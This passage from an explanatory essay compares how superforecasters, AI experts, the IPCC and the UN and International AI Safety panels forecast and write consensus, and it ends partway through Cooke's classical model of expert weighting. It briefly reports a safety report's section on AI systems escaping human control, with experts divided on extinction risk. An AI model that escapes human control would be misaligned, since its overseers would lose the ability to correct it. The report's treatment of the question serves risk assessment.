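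The superforecasters may have been responding to new evidence rather than deferring to the AI specialists. Both groups had watched AI improve for another nine months, and those who had expected the least progress had the most to revise. An economist and an engineer on a panel may move toward the same estimate after reading the same surprising test result, even if they never speak.

On some questions, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median date for artificial general intelligence, 2047 instead of 2050. Deference can't easily explain these answers, because someone who simply adopts a specialist's estimate would not give an earlier date.

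Deference may still explain part of the change on the impact question. The institute publishes the panel's results, so a superforecaster could have read the experts' 2025 forecasts and moved towards them. Testing this would require showing the experts' forecasts to only a random subset of superforecasters. The public's small change doesn't show that ordinary people refuse to defer, because many may never have seen an expert forecast.

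Some of the panel's questions require panelists to predict what the panel itself will conclude. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. After critics objected, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for events. Panelists also predict when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. They can give similar answers to such questions because they make similar guesses about their colleagues, even if they disagree about AI.

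The agreement may also be a smaller change from 2022 than it seems. The tournament's widest disagreement was over whether AI would kill people on a vast scale, whereas the impact scale measures how much AI will matter, for good or ill. A superforecaster could rate AI as important as electricity and still put the risk of extinction far below a specialist's estimate. In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned group had already agreed that very powerful AI was likely this century.

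### How the 2025 forecasts have turned out

If superforecasters have been moving towards the experts, the next question is whether the experts were right. The main record of the experts' accuracy so far comes from the panel's own reports and a review by one of its members, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, for example, describes a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, in which the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

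The table compares several forecasts with later results. The first two rows concern the programming test and METR's task-length benchmark.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey; Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
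| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: about 4% | 5.7% |
| AI helps substantially to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Median expert: 60% chance by 2040 | Todd reports an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

The programming result is imprecise because the test had only 15 problems at the time, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a comment under the institute's report. But the other results were also higher or came earlier than expected, and Todd reports the same for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had expected AI to master it by the end of 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

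Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. This ranking agrees with the tournament's four AI results and suggests that superforecasters would have been more accurate on capability questions in 2025 if they had moved closer to the specialists' forecasts.

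This evidence is limited because Todd chose which forecasts to review and had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030. He does report his own misses, such as his prediction that models would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, when they reached 40% a year early. The misses also aren't independent. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts about programming, mathematics and revenue will all tend to be too low, so five misses are weaker evidence than five separate mistakes would be.

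Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. On those questions, the panel's non-specialists would have gained little accuracy by deferring to more bullish colleagues.

Even on AI capabilities, specialists were sometimes very wrong. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem. Todd dates an AI solution to September 2026. A panel member who deferred to the typical AI researcher would have been off by about 28 years.

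People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed 421 people's predictions about 2025. Most were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, and nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On a test of machine-learning research, they predicted 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13. They underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test, expecting 62% when models reached 82%.

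The forecasters were less accurate about outcomes outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Some of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. Still, familiarity with AI seems to help more with predicting how systems will score next year than with predicting how customers or voters will respond.

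### Do policymakers defer too much?

Some critics think governments defer too readily to AI specialists, even though superforecasters may be too slow to do so. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) argued that American officials had chosen technologists to lead AI policy, including on questions that engineers are poorly placed to answer. Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, agreed that governments need more technical staff, but he objected that officials had left out people who understand labour markets, law, education and other fields that AI will affect.

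Much of Mittelsteadt's evidence concerns appointments. On the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, 22 of the 26 members were technologists, academic computer scientists or technology executives. When Congress set up a task force on giving researchers access to computing power and data, it required all 12 leaders to be technical experts. Yet the task force had to judge a partly economic question, whether the cost of computing kept people outside the big companies from developing AI. Its 104-page report described in detail how to run the proposed service but, by his count, spent only two paragraphs on the nature of the problem. He thinks computing costs were usually not a serious barrier.

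The task force is Mittelsteadt's best example, because its members answered a question outside their expertise and apparently treated it as a design problem. It is weaker evidence of deference in the strict sense, since Congress may have wanted engineers for their practical skill without intending to adopt their beliefs about markets. Mittelsteadt also notes that the British government took AI risk more seriously soon after Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of leading AI companies. Sunak may have deferred to them, but he may also have found their arguments convincing or reacted to the same new AI systems that had alarmed them. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that nobody can measure such influence.

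His article is an opinion piece from August 2023, when politicians were hurrying to understand ChatGPT. Even then he saw some improvement, such as a White House meeting with labour and civil rights advocates.

Politicians could still defer more than superforecasters do, because they face different conditions. The sceptics in the 2023 study had a median of 80 hours to examine the arguments and knew that others might score their forecasts. A senator may have an afternoon's hearing and no forecasting record to protect. If things go wrong, the senator can also defend having followed a famous engineer more easily than having ignored one. Most lay members of a technical panel are closer to the senator's position, as were the London panel members who took large claims about AI more or less as given.

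Both criticisms can be right because they concern different questions. Superforecasters gave specialists too little weight on how quickly models would improve at mathematics and reading. If Mittelsteadt is correct, Congress gave them too much weight on why smaller companies struggle to compete. A panel risks giving its engineers too much weight if it asks them about everything, and too little if it has learned to distrust them.

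### What employees know and what they stand to gain

The panelist who knows most about what an AI system does may also be the least impartial, because many of the best-informed AI specialists work for companies that sell AI. They can see unreleased models and internal test results, sometimes months before anyone else. They may also own shares in the company and need investors and customers to believe in its products.

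The recent record offers some support for listening to AI company leaders. Todd finds that forecasters would have done fairly well by assuming that whatever these leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. This adjustment allows for the leaders' optimism while still using their knowledge. However, it is based on 18 months of unusually fast progress. If AI had stalled in 2025, the same predictions would have looked like salesmanship, and a panel can't know in advance whether progress will continue or stall.

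Some leaders made much bolder claims than others. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In May he said AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Access to unreleased models is a much better reason to trust his prediction about AI's abilities than his prediction about jobs.

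Ordinary employees may be less bullish than their bosses. In the expert panel's first surveys, people from industry made much the same predictions as computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. If working in the industry strongly inflated people's forecasts or gave them a large advantage in knowledge, the difference should have been clearer. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A real difference among those 20 could easily fail to move the group's median, and the effects of better access and financial interest might also partly cancel out.

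An employee's interests are harder to correct for on risk questions because they can push an estimate either way. A company may want to play down a danger to avoid regulation, or emphasise it to make its systems sound powerful. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in 2023 for a licensing system for powerful AI models. Licensing might reduce real dangers, and it might also protect established companies from new competitors. If a panel lowered every risk estimate from an AI company, it would make the ones that were already too low less accurate.

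Panels can reduce the problem by asking employees to separate what they have measured from what they expect. Other members can ask to see a test result or have an outside evaluator repeat the test. They can't check a prediction this way, so they have to rely on the employee's track record.

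## How IPCC authors and AI science panels write a consensus

The Forecasting Research Institute can publish the estimates of experts and superforecasters side by side because the two groups do not have to agree. Scientific bodies that advise governments usually publish a consensus text, whose wording their members have agreed on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that published its first assessment of climate research in 1990, has the best-studied record of writing such texts. Two newer groups now write similar reports about AI.

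### Agreeing on a sentence

Pooling, or combining separate estimates by a formula, doesn't require agreement. The example panel's average was 32%, though no member gave that estimate. If the six had to write a sentence together, the engineers would reject "the system will probably fail" and the lawyer would reject "the system has a good chance of passing". All six could accept "the system could pass within a year", because it is true whether the chance is the lawyer's 10% or the first engineer's 60%. A minister reading that sentence couldn't tell that the members' estimates differed by a factor of six.

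If members can't find wording they all accept, they can widen a range until it covers everyone's view, or drop the subject. Dropping it is riskier, because readers may assume that a danger missing from the report is small.

Consensus texts also have advantages. They can explain the reasons for a finding, and governments find it harder to dismiss a conclusion that scientists from many countries have signed. Standring's *Participant Diversity* quotes an IPCC contributor who thought that half a dozen European men could write a good climate report, but that it would have "a fraction of the impact". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the same tension for AI, where governments want assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

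### How the IPCC writes a chapter

IPCC authors assess published research and do no new studies for the report. National contact points and observer organisations nominate experts, and the heads of three working groups choose among them. For the sixth assessment they picked 721 people from 2,858 nominees. According to Standring, coordinating lead authors manage a chapter, lead authors draft it, and review editors check that the chapter team has responded properly to every comment.

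Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Government delegates then approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, with authors present to defend the science. The delegates don't edit the long chapters this way, so a disagreement that a chapter describes in detail may get only a clause in the summary, or be left out.

The IPCC's procedures ask authors to describe differing scientific views, especially where these matter to policy. But Standring finds that the IPCC still makes communicating expert consensus a priority and gives critical voices limited room. He contrasts it with the equivalent body for biodiversity, which shows disagreement more openly.

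### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors use two scales to describe uncertainty. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far it and the experts agree. Likelihood is a probability expressed in fixed words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
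| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales measure different things. Anyone can have very high confidence that a fair die is unlikely to land on six, because the 17% probability is well understood. A geologist might have low confidence in any statement about an unexplored fault.

Fixed terms are more informative than "could", but they are still coarse. The example panel's average of 32% counts as "unlikely". If the economist had said 40% instead of 30%, the average would have been just over 33%, and the panel would have had to write "about as likely as not". Readers can also mistake a "likely range" for the full range of possibilities. If a range has a 66% chance of containing the true value and the remaining probability is split evenly, there is about a 17% chance that the true value is above the range.

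The rules for combining the scales have a larger effect on rare dangers. Under the guidance that Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote for IPCC authors in 2010, a likelihood term normally implies high or very high confidence. Authors therefore tend to give a poorly understood process a confidence level but no probability. This accurately reflects the evidence, but it leaves planners without a number where they have the least idea what to assume.

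The same guidance warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that each author write down their own assessment of uncertainty before the group discusses it, but leaves the choice to each team.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, so a warming ocean can melt it from underneath. If it collapsed, the sea would eventually rise by several metres. Brennan (2024), in *Rising Seas, Unknown Future*, summarises a study by the climate scientist Robert Kopp and colleagues of how successive IPCC reports described this danger:

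| Report | Description of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Unlikely within the next century |
| 1995 | Low likelihood |
| 2001 | Very unlikely |
| 2007 | Authors could not assess the chance |
| 2013 | No precise probability, but medium confidence that a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century |
| 2019 | Low confidence in estimates above the likely range; deep uncertainty |
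| 2021 | No probability, but a separate high-impact case that adds more than a metre by 2100 |

In the third assessment, in 2001, "very unlikely" meant a chance of 1% to 10%. The fourth, six years later, gave no figure. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why. Part of the reason was new scientific information, which had made IPCC authors less sure of the earlier view. But O'Reilly and colleagues also found causes inside the IPCC, including how it selected people for the writing groups and how they worked together. For example, the third assessment had a chapter devoted to sea level, while the fourth divided the subject among chapters on oceans, ice and projections.

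The missing estimate made the headline numbers easy to misread. The third assessment projected a rise of 9 to 88 cm by 2100. The fourth projected 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but its range left out any future acceleration in ice flow. The report disclosed this omission and said that larger values could not be ruled out. A reader who compared only the two ranges would have concluded that the worst case had fallen by 29 cm, when the IPCC had become less certain about it.

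The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report is the clearest example of a disagreement disappearing from a consensus text. Leaving out a number was reasonable, since a number from models nobody trusts may give planners false assurance. But publishing a precise range for everything else may have been a mistake, because people quote ranges and forget the notes underneath.

### A separate line for the worst case

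The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report took another approach to projecting sea-level rise. It gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under very high emissions, and separately described a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline in which ice shelves break up early and tall ice cliffs collapse. Together, these processes could add more than a metre. The summary for policymakers plots this outcome as a separate curve.

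Clase's *New study unveils the human and scientific dimensions of IPCC sea level* reports on researchers who watched the chapter's 18 authors reach this solution. The researchers attended all four lead-author meetings and conducted 71 interviews with the authors. The authors had strong, conflicting views about the newer ice-sheet research, and reviewers added their own. The lead researcher, Jessica O'Reilly, said scientists would normally wait for such a dispute to settle, but the IPCC's deadlines didn't allow it.

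A separate curve lets authors who doubt the new research and authors who accept it sign the same chapter, because the disputed process stays in the report but outside the main range. Coastal planners can also use the curve. For example, the owner of a power station can check whether the station would survive an extra metre of water without knowing exactly how probable that is.

The label "low-likelihood" is awkward, however, because it sounds like a probability, and the authors say they can't reliably estimate one. Someone deciding how much to spend on a sea wall would want to know whether the chance is nearer 10% or 0.1%. Kopp considers the sixth assessment's approach the most effective so far, though he helped lead the chapter that used it.

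### What a pooled estimate looks like

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) did put numbers on the ice sheets. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, they asked 22 specialists for probability ranges and combined the answers, giving more weight to specialists who had done well on calibration questions. The table shows how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100:

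| Warming | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Under the combined judgment, the 95th percentile has a one-in-twenty chance of being exceeded. In the warmer case it is more than three times the median, so most of the danger lies at the unlikely but severe end of the range. When Bamber and colleagues added the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise passed two metres.

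That two-metre figure is a 95th percentile, while the top of the IPCC's likely range is roughly an 83rd, so comparing them directly would be unfair. Over the same percentile range, Bamber and colleagues put total sea-level rise in the warmer case at 79 to 174 cm, against the IPCC's 63 to 101 cm. The warming assumptions differ slightly, but the upper ends are still far apart.

Pooling estimates preserves minority opinions that agreed wording may hide. Suppose, as an invented example, that 18 of 20 experts give a collapse a 1% chance and the other two give it 30%. The plain average is 3.9%, and the two worried experts account for more than three-quarters of it. In a discussion, the 18 might well persuade the two to accept "very unlikely", which covers both 1% and 3.9%. A planner would then not learn that the average estimate is almost four times what most of the experts believe.

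The pooled figure could still be wrong. Nobody can check it until 2100, and a few alarmed specialists can raise an average whether or not they know something the others don't. The two methods also overlap in practice. The Sixth Assessment Report drew on Bamber and colleagues' estimates for its high-end projections, and Kopp worked on both.

### Does consensus trim the upper tail?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists are biased towards less alarming predictions, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". They pointed to aspects of climate change that IPCC reports had under-predicted and to the missing West Antarctic estimate. In their view, scientists value restraint and scepticism, and so demand stronger proof for dramatic claims than for mild ones.

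Requiring agreement could strengthen this tendency. If every author must be able to defend a sentence, the most doubtful author has a partial veto over frightening claims. The same veto should apply to unusually reassuring claims, but an author who leaves one out is unlikely to be accused of alarmism.

Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that IPCC reports had sometimes predicted too much change, though less often than too little. Temperature forecasts also fit their argument poorly. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with later warming, and 14 were once the researchers accounted for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on climate. If scientists' habits biased every prediction downward, temperature projections should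 have been too low as well. The bias, if it exists, may be confined to poorly understood processes such as ice-sheet collapse.

The claim about the upper tail is also hard to test against outcomes. If ice melts faster than a central forecast, the central estimate may have been too low, but that is little evidence about whether the authors cut off the upper tail. Even if ten independent forecasts all had accurate 95th percentiles, there would be a 40% chance that at least one outcome exceeded its forecast's 95th percentile. A better test would compare authors' private estimates with the range they later agreed to publish. If the published upper limit was regularly lower than the average of the private ones, the consensus process would be responsible.

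The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Brysse and colleagues make. IPCC authors have at least once left a severe possibility out of their main numbers because they couldn't agree how to estimate it. The evidence doesn't show whether they also lower the estimates they do publish. The critics are also not a large independent group. Michael Oppenheimer, for instance, co-wrote the least-drama paper, the Bamber elicitation and both studies of how IPCC authors handled the ice sheets.

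### Who is heard in an author team

If wording depends on discussion, it matters who speaks and who gives way. An IPCC task group on gender sent a survey to 1,520 contributors and received 533 replies. More than a third of the respondents thought male scientists dominated discussion and writing. The answers of women and men differed considerably:

| Survey answer | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen a woman ignored | 52% | 30% |
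| Had seen a woman patronised | 41% | 27% |
| Had seen someone take credit for a woman's idea | 38% | 24% |
| Agreed that discussions represented all points of view | 64% | 78% |
| Lacked confidence to challenge others, as a barrier | 40% | 26% |

At least three-quarters of respondents nevertheless rated their own experience of being respected and listened to as good or excellent. Women were more likely to reply than men (39% against 28%), and people who had a bad experience may also have been more likely to reply. The figures for what people had seen don't show how many incidents occurred, because ten people in a meeting can all witness the same one.

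Language affects influence too. Several respondents had been dismissed because of limited English, or had seen it happen to colleagues, and about a quarter named their own writing skills as a barrier. Both are probably greater handicaps in writing a consensus text than in answering a poll of experts. A glaciologist can give a probability in a few words, but needs fluent English to argue over whether a sentence should read "cannot be excluded" or "is possible". The person who writes the first draft also has an advantage over everyone who must ask for changes.

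The share of women on IPCC author teams has grown. The IPCC's *Progress Reports Gender Action Team* (2026) lists 664 authors for the three main reports of the seventh assessment, of whom 46% are women. The share is 51.8% in the group on climate impacts, 43% in the group on physical science and 41.6% in the group on limiting climate change. The document gives a share of 44% for the sixth assessment, but the gender task group reported one-third, up from 8% in 1990. The two counts probably cover different sets of authors, so the increase since the sixth assessment could be small or large.

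Of the new authors, 51.4% come from developing countries or economies in transition, a category that includes some former communist countries. Standring's figures for earlier reports use a narrower definition. The global South has three-quarters of the world's people but supplied a little over a third of authors, and its poorer countries supplied 14% in the sixth assessment. Even these numbers may overstate the variety of views, because many authors from the South trained or built their careers in northern institutions.

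Natural scientists have also outnumbered social scientists. This imbalance does little harm to estimates of how fast a glacier will slide, but much more to estimates of how many people a flood will displace. Each chapter needs a different mix, so a single target for the whole organisation can't correct the imbalance.

All of this evidence is about participation and perceived dominance. To show that dominance altered an estimate, researchers would need to know what the quieter authors believed beforehand and whether the published text moved away from it, and the surveys didn't collect that information. O'Reilly and colleagues come closest to showing such an effect, because they link the loss of the West Antarctic projection partly to who was in the writing groups, but they don't claim that forceful men silenced colleagues who had the correct estimate.

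Participants at an IPCC expert meeting in September 2025 recommended that organisers monitor speaking times and let people submit questions anonymously. Both measures would probably help quieter authors, but speaking times are a poor guide to who shapes the text, since one short objection from a senior author can get a sentence removed. Dated private estimates would be more useful, and IPCC guidance has suggested since 2010 that authors write them down.

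### The UN's panel on AI

The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It is a mixed-expertise panel, with members who have experience building AI, applying it, and studying its policy and ethics. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied and the General Assembly appointed 40 (19 women and 21 men), with no more than two from any country. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

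The AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, whereas IPCC assessments take years. The United Nations (2026) expects the AI panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

Governments don't approve the UN AI panel's summary line by line, and the FAQ states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) describes its content as a "broad consensus" among members and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It doesn't identify the points some members rejected.

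*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel has played down disagreement, although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The paper calls for the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions and adopt calibrated terms for uncertainty. Co-author Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

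The charge doesn't fully apply to the economics section, which openly presents conflicting forecasts. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. But the section doesn't put the forecasts on a common scale. It mixes productivity with total output, and ten-year changes with annual rates. The main text also describes a median of 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth, while the footnote describes it as total productivity growth. If the footnote is right, the figure includes some growth unrelated to AI.

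The passage on jobs is a better example of smoothing. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel reconciles these findings by treating them as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but nobody has shown that the findings are compatible. The American figure covers only young workers in certain jobs, and economists might also disagree about whether AI caused the decline.

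The wording on the largest risks could hide almost any disagreement. The executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability or confidence level. Both the sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study could have agreed to that sentence, even though the two groups' median estimates differed more than a hundredfold.

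Tucker and colleagues can't show that the panel's members are this divided, because the panel hasn't published its deliberations. They infer it because 40 experts from different fields rarely agree on so much. The inference is reasonable, and the panel could easily confirm or refute it by publishing its members' estimates anonymously. Calibrated terms would help less than Tucker and colleagues suggest. The IPCC already had them in 2007, but its authors still gave no probability for the ice sheet.

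Agreed definitions can also leave things out. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the panel for defining AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. Elsewhere in its report, the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, and it devotes a section to the few companies that build the most advanced models. Readers of the whole report will therefore see the human role, but Salvaggio's concern is more serious if lawmakers copy only the definition.

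### The International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out five months before the UN panel's report and depends less on agreement. More than 30 writers produced it under Bengio, who has final responsibility. Nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave technical feedback. The writers decided which comments to accept, so a government or company could object to a sentence but not block it.

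This arrangement makes it easier to print opposing views. Bengio and colleagues include a section on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems escape human control and people can't easily regain it. They write that some experts find human extinction plausible and others consider such outcomes implausible. They trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them, so a reader can see what sort of evidence might settle it.

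Readers can't tell from the section how many experts hold each view, because "some experts" could mean three people or half the profession. They also can't tell which of the report's own contributors hold each view. The section cites six works for the first position and four for the second, but these counts don't show how common each view is in the field.

In the chapter on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues report forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Reporting only a simple average of 14% would have hidden this gap, and writing "experts think this is possible" would have hidden the estimates as well. Bengio and colleagues also write that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. They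 don't specify which forecasters, though 18% would have been a decrease for the specialists.

Readers can also check numerical forecasts later, whereas nobody could prove wrong a forecast that AI would make "major progress" in mathematics. Bengio and colleagues cite experts who gave even odds that AI would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems of the FrontierMath benchmark. The UN panel's report, published that July, puts the best score on the benchmark's first three tiers at 88%, so those experts were plainly too cautious.

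The report presents four OECD scenarios for the overall course of AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It describes all four as plausible and gives no probabilities. Like the IPCC's storyline, the scenarios let planners prepare for outcomes whose likelihood experts can't agree on, but they are less useful for deciding what to prepare for first.

The two AI reports agree on much, including that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because proof of harm may arrive too late to act on. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because the groups behind them overlap. Bengio led the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel that wrote the other, and at least two more panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the safety report.

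## Combining separate estimates with equal or performance-based weights

If the UN's AI panel published its members' private estimates, readers would still have to interpret up to forty different numbers. Pooling would combine them into one, but whoever chooses the formula must decide how much weight to give each member's estimate and what to assume about the evidence behind the estimates.

### Three ways to average six probabilities

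The example panel's private estimates were 60%, 50%, 30%, 20%, 20% and 10%. Three common formulas give every member the same weight:

- The mean is (p₁ + … + pₙ) ÷ n. For the panel, 190 ÷ 6 gives about 32%.
- The median is the middle estimate or, with an even number of members, the point halfway between the two middle ones. Here that is halfway between 20% and 30%, or 25%.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). It then takes O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) and turns the result back into a probability, O ÷ (1 + O). The panel's odds are 1.5, 1, 0.43, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.11. Their product is about 0.0045, the sixth root of that is 0.41, and the pooled probability is 29%.

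The formulas differ most in how they treat an extreme estimate. Suppose the lawyer had given a much lower number and everyone else had stayed put:

| Lawyer's estimate | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 25% | 29% |
| 1% | 30% | 25% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 25% | 16% |

The mean is sensible when members have seen much the same evidence and differ because of random errors, which partly cancel out. It also suits a chair who thinks one member is right but can't tell which. The median is safer if some members may have misread the question, as the lawyer may have done, but it also discounts a lone member's extreme estimate, even when that member has good reason for it.

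The geometric mean of odds treats a move from 1% to 0.1% as about as large as a move from 50% to 9%. This is reasonable if members choose their small probabilities with care. Otherwise, one careless 0.1% can pull down the panel's estimate, and a single 0% makes it zero whatever the others believe. *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to the formula for this reason. If one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.0000001%, the geometric mean of odds is about 0.0003%, while the plain mean is 0.5%. The expert who said 1% may well have considered the reasons for a much lower number and rejected them. For a panel judging a severe harm, the plain mean is usually the better default.

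### When to push the pooled figure away from 50%

All three formulas give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, which can be a mistake when members hold different evidence. Suppose a system has an even chance of passing its test. An engineer reads a trial report, an epidemiologist reads an unrelated report, and each arrives at 70%. Each report multiplies the odds of a pass by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. If the two had read the same report, the right answer would be 70%.

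An average gives 70% in both cases. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that, in general, a weighted average doesn't behave like a forecast based on all the forecasters' separate information. They recommend "extremizing" it, which means moving it further from its starting point. For probabilities, a simple method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.5 would move the example panel's mean from 32% to 24%.

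That adjustment treats 50% as the starting point, which may be wrong. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, build in the base rate, meaning the probability that everyone would give before looking at any evidence of their own. If all the members' evidence is independent, the pooled odds are

base odds × (o₁ ÷ base odds) × … × (oₙ ÷ base odds)

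The six estimates on the example panel combine to 0.4% with a base rate of 50% and to 82% with a base rate of 20%. The result rises because, at the lower base rate, the engineers' numbers are strong evidence for a pass and the estimates of 20% are no evidence either way. Neither answer is believable, since six people judging the same AI system will have read many of the same reports. But the example shows that a chair who doesn't know the base rate can push the estimate in the wrong direction.

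Lowering the panel's 32% therefore makes sense only if members started from a base rate above 32%, hold largely separate evidence and aren't already overconfident. If four of them have moved their estimates halfway towards the first engineer's, the panel has less separate evidence to combine, and extremizing would count the engineer's opinion again. The size of the adjustment should be based on past questions where similar panels' estimates can be checked.

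### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights ignore any evidence organisers could gather about who estimates well. The best-known method for gathering it is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Nuclear regulators, the World Health Organization, volcanologists on Montserrat and the specialists who estimated ice-sheet losses have all used it. The model is named after classical statistical testing because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to check against data.

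The model works with quantities, such as the share of novices who finish a procedure, because a range reveals more about an expert than a single yes-or-no probability does. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the procedure:

1. The organisers write calibration questions, often about ten, from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organisers know them or soon will.
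2. For every calibration question and every question of real interest, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert who answers 10, 30 and 60 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 10, an even chance that it is below 30 and a 5% chance that it is above 60.
3. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which is a measure of calibration. The three percentiles create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.
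4. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by informativeness. An expert whose accuracy falls below a cutoff gets no weight.
6. The analyst averages the experts' whole probability distributions using these weights, tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the pool the best score.

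For the accuracy score, let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true values that fell in the four intervals, p₁ to p₄ the expected shares and N the number of questions. The analyst calculates

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)]

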